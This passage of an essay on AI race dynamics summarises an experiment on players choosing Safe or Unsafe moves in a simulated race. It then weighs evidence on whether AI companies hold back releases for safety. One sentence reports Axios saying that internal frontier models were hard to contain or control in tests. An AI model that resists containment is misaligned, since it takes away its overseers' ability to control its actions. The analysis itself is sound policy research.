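Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race like the ones in the models. They based the game on a model by Han and others in *To regulate or not*. Two participants play competing companies. In every round, both choose at the same time between Safe, which moves their company one step forward, and Unsafe, which moves it one and a half steps.

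Players also earn a little money each round. Two Safe players get 1 unit each and two Unsafe players get 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds, and it has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

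A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe.

A player can beat a rival who always plays Safe by choosing Unsafe just once. Over nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90%, that one choice carries a 10% chance of a setback and raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to about 99. If both players always choose Unsafe, each has an expected payoff of only about 7.

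Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and assigned each pair to a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Their main analysis covers 338 people and starts from the second round. The last column of the table follows from the game's rules for a race of nine rounds, the average length. Two players who always chose Safe would get 59 each at any risk level.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Payoff to each if both always choose Unsafe |
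|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 7 |

The comparison between risk levels is the closest thing here to a test of offsetting. Participants chose Unsafe no more often at 60% risk than at 90%, so the offset share was about zero. Full offsetting would have required them to choose it about 85% of the time. At 10%, they chose Unsafe 8 percentage points more often than at 60%, but each Unsafe choice carried only a sixth as much risk. The average risk they built up fell from about 33% to 6%, and the offset share was about 0.03.

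However, the design could not have shown a large offset at 10%. Even if everyone had always chosen Unsafe, the risk would have been only 10%, which gives an offset share of about 0.16. The comparison between 90% and 60% is more informative, because players could have offset the whole improvement but didn't.

The small rise at 10% is also uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare only 60% and 90%, and added the 10% group after participants did not behave as their original model predicted. South Africans made up 69% of that group, compared with 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. The rise is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and not significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

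Participants also responded less to risk than a game-theoretic calculation would suggest. When Fernández Domingos and Han restricted players to four simple strategies, the best strategy at 90% risk was to begin with Safe and then copy the rival. At 60% and 10%, it was better to begin with Unsafe. Their model can reproduce participants' much weaker response to risk, but it fits best when payoffs have very little influence on which strategies spread.

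### A rival's last move and falling behind

Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one of the main estimates, a participant who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after an Unsafe move by the rival. In the statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han specified in advance, the figure is about 57%, and the effect just misses statistical significance. That model allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, a difference that can look like a response to the rival's last move.

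The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step behind raised a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This estimate is only just statistically significant if the analysis includes each player's first choice, and not significant otherwise. Players who had just chosen Unsafe showed the opposite pattern and were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead.

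These findings came from exploratory analyses after the planned tests found nothing, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading them as cause and effect. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition itself made people less careful. Each pair played at a single risk level, so nobody experienced a fall in risk during the game. The setback harmed only the player who suffered it, so the experiment leaves out the hazard externality. Participants played for a few pounds, which is a poor substitute for what an AI company stands to gain or lose.

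### Whether AI firms hold back

A developer that safety concerns aren't restraining has no caution to relax when safety improves. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that these concerns do restrain some AI firms, though the effect is clearer in what they release than in what they build.

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed time for more safety tests and could not take the model back once it was out. OpenAI released it the following month. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, citing the model's ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic said it wanted better safeguards before making such models widely available.

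Both explanations come from the companies themselves. A delay can also give a company time to improve its product, and limited access can save scarce computing power, so outsiders cannot be sure how much of the restraint came from safety concerns. The training run that Anthropic postponed in November 2026 is a rarer case, because the delay affected development as well as release.

That month, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. These models had been hard to contain or control in tests, and many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

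The report documents what employees believed, but it does not establish that the models were still internal because of safety concerns. Companies normally have unreleased models that they are still testing or that cost too much to offer widely. If safety was the main obstacle, better safeguards could lead companies to release much more capable systems, which could offset much of the safety gain. Withholding a model from the public also does little to slow development if the company uses it for its own research. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

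The influence of rivals is easier to document. In February 2026, Anthropic referred to its competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI had already stated in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Both cases show that a company's caution can depend on what its rivals do, but they are not examples of offsetting because they involve responses to competition rather than to safety progress.

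The clearest connection between safeguards and more capable releases is in the companies' own rules. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections against theft of the model and its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy required these protections for sufficiently dangerous models, and Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was one but could not rule it out. In July, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology and released it with additional safeguards.

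Under such rules, better safeguards can allow a company to release a model it would otherwise have to withhold. This is the mechanism behind Trammell's suggestion about reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the rules do not show what the companies would have done without the safeguards. Anthropic might have withheld Claude Opus 4, released a weaker version or changed its policy, as it later changed its pledge to pause. If it would have released the same model anyway, the safeguards reduced the risk with no offset. If it would have withheld the model, the safeguards did not directly reduce risk, and the release added whatever risk remained.
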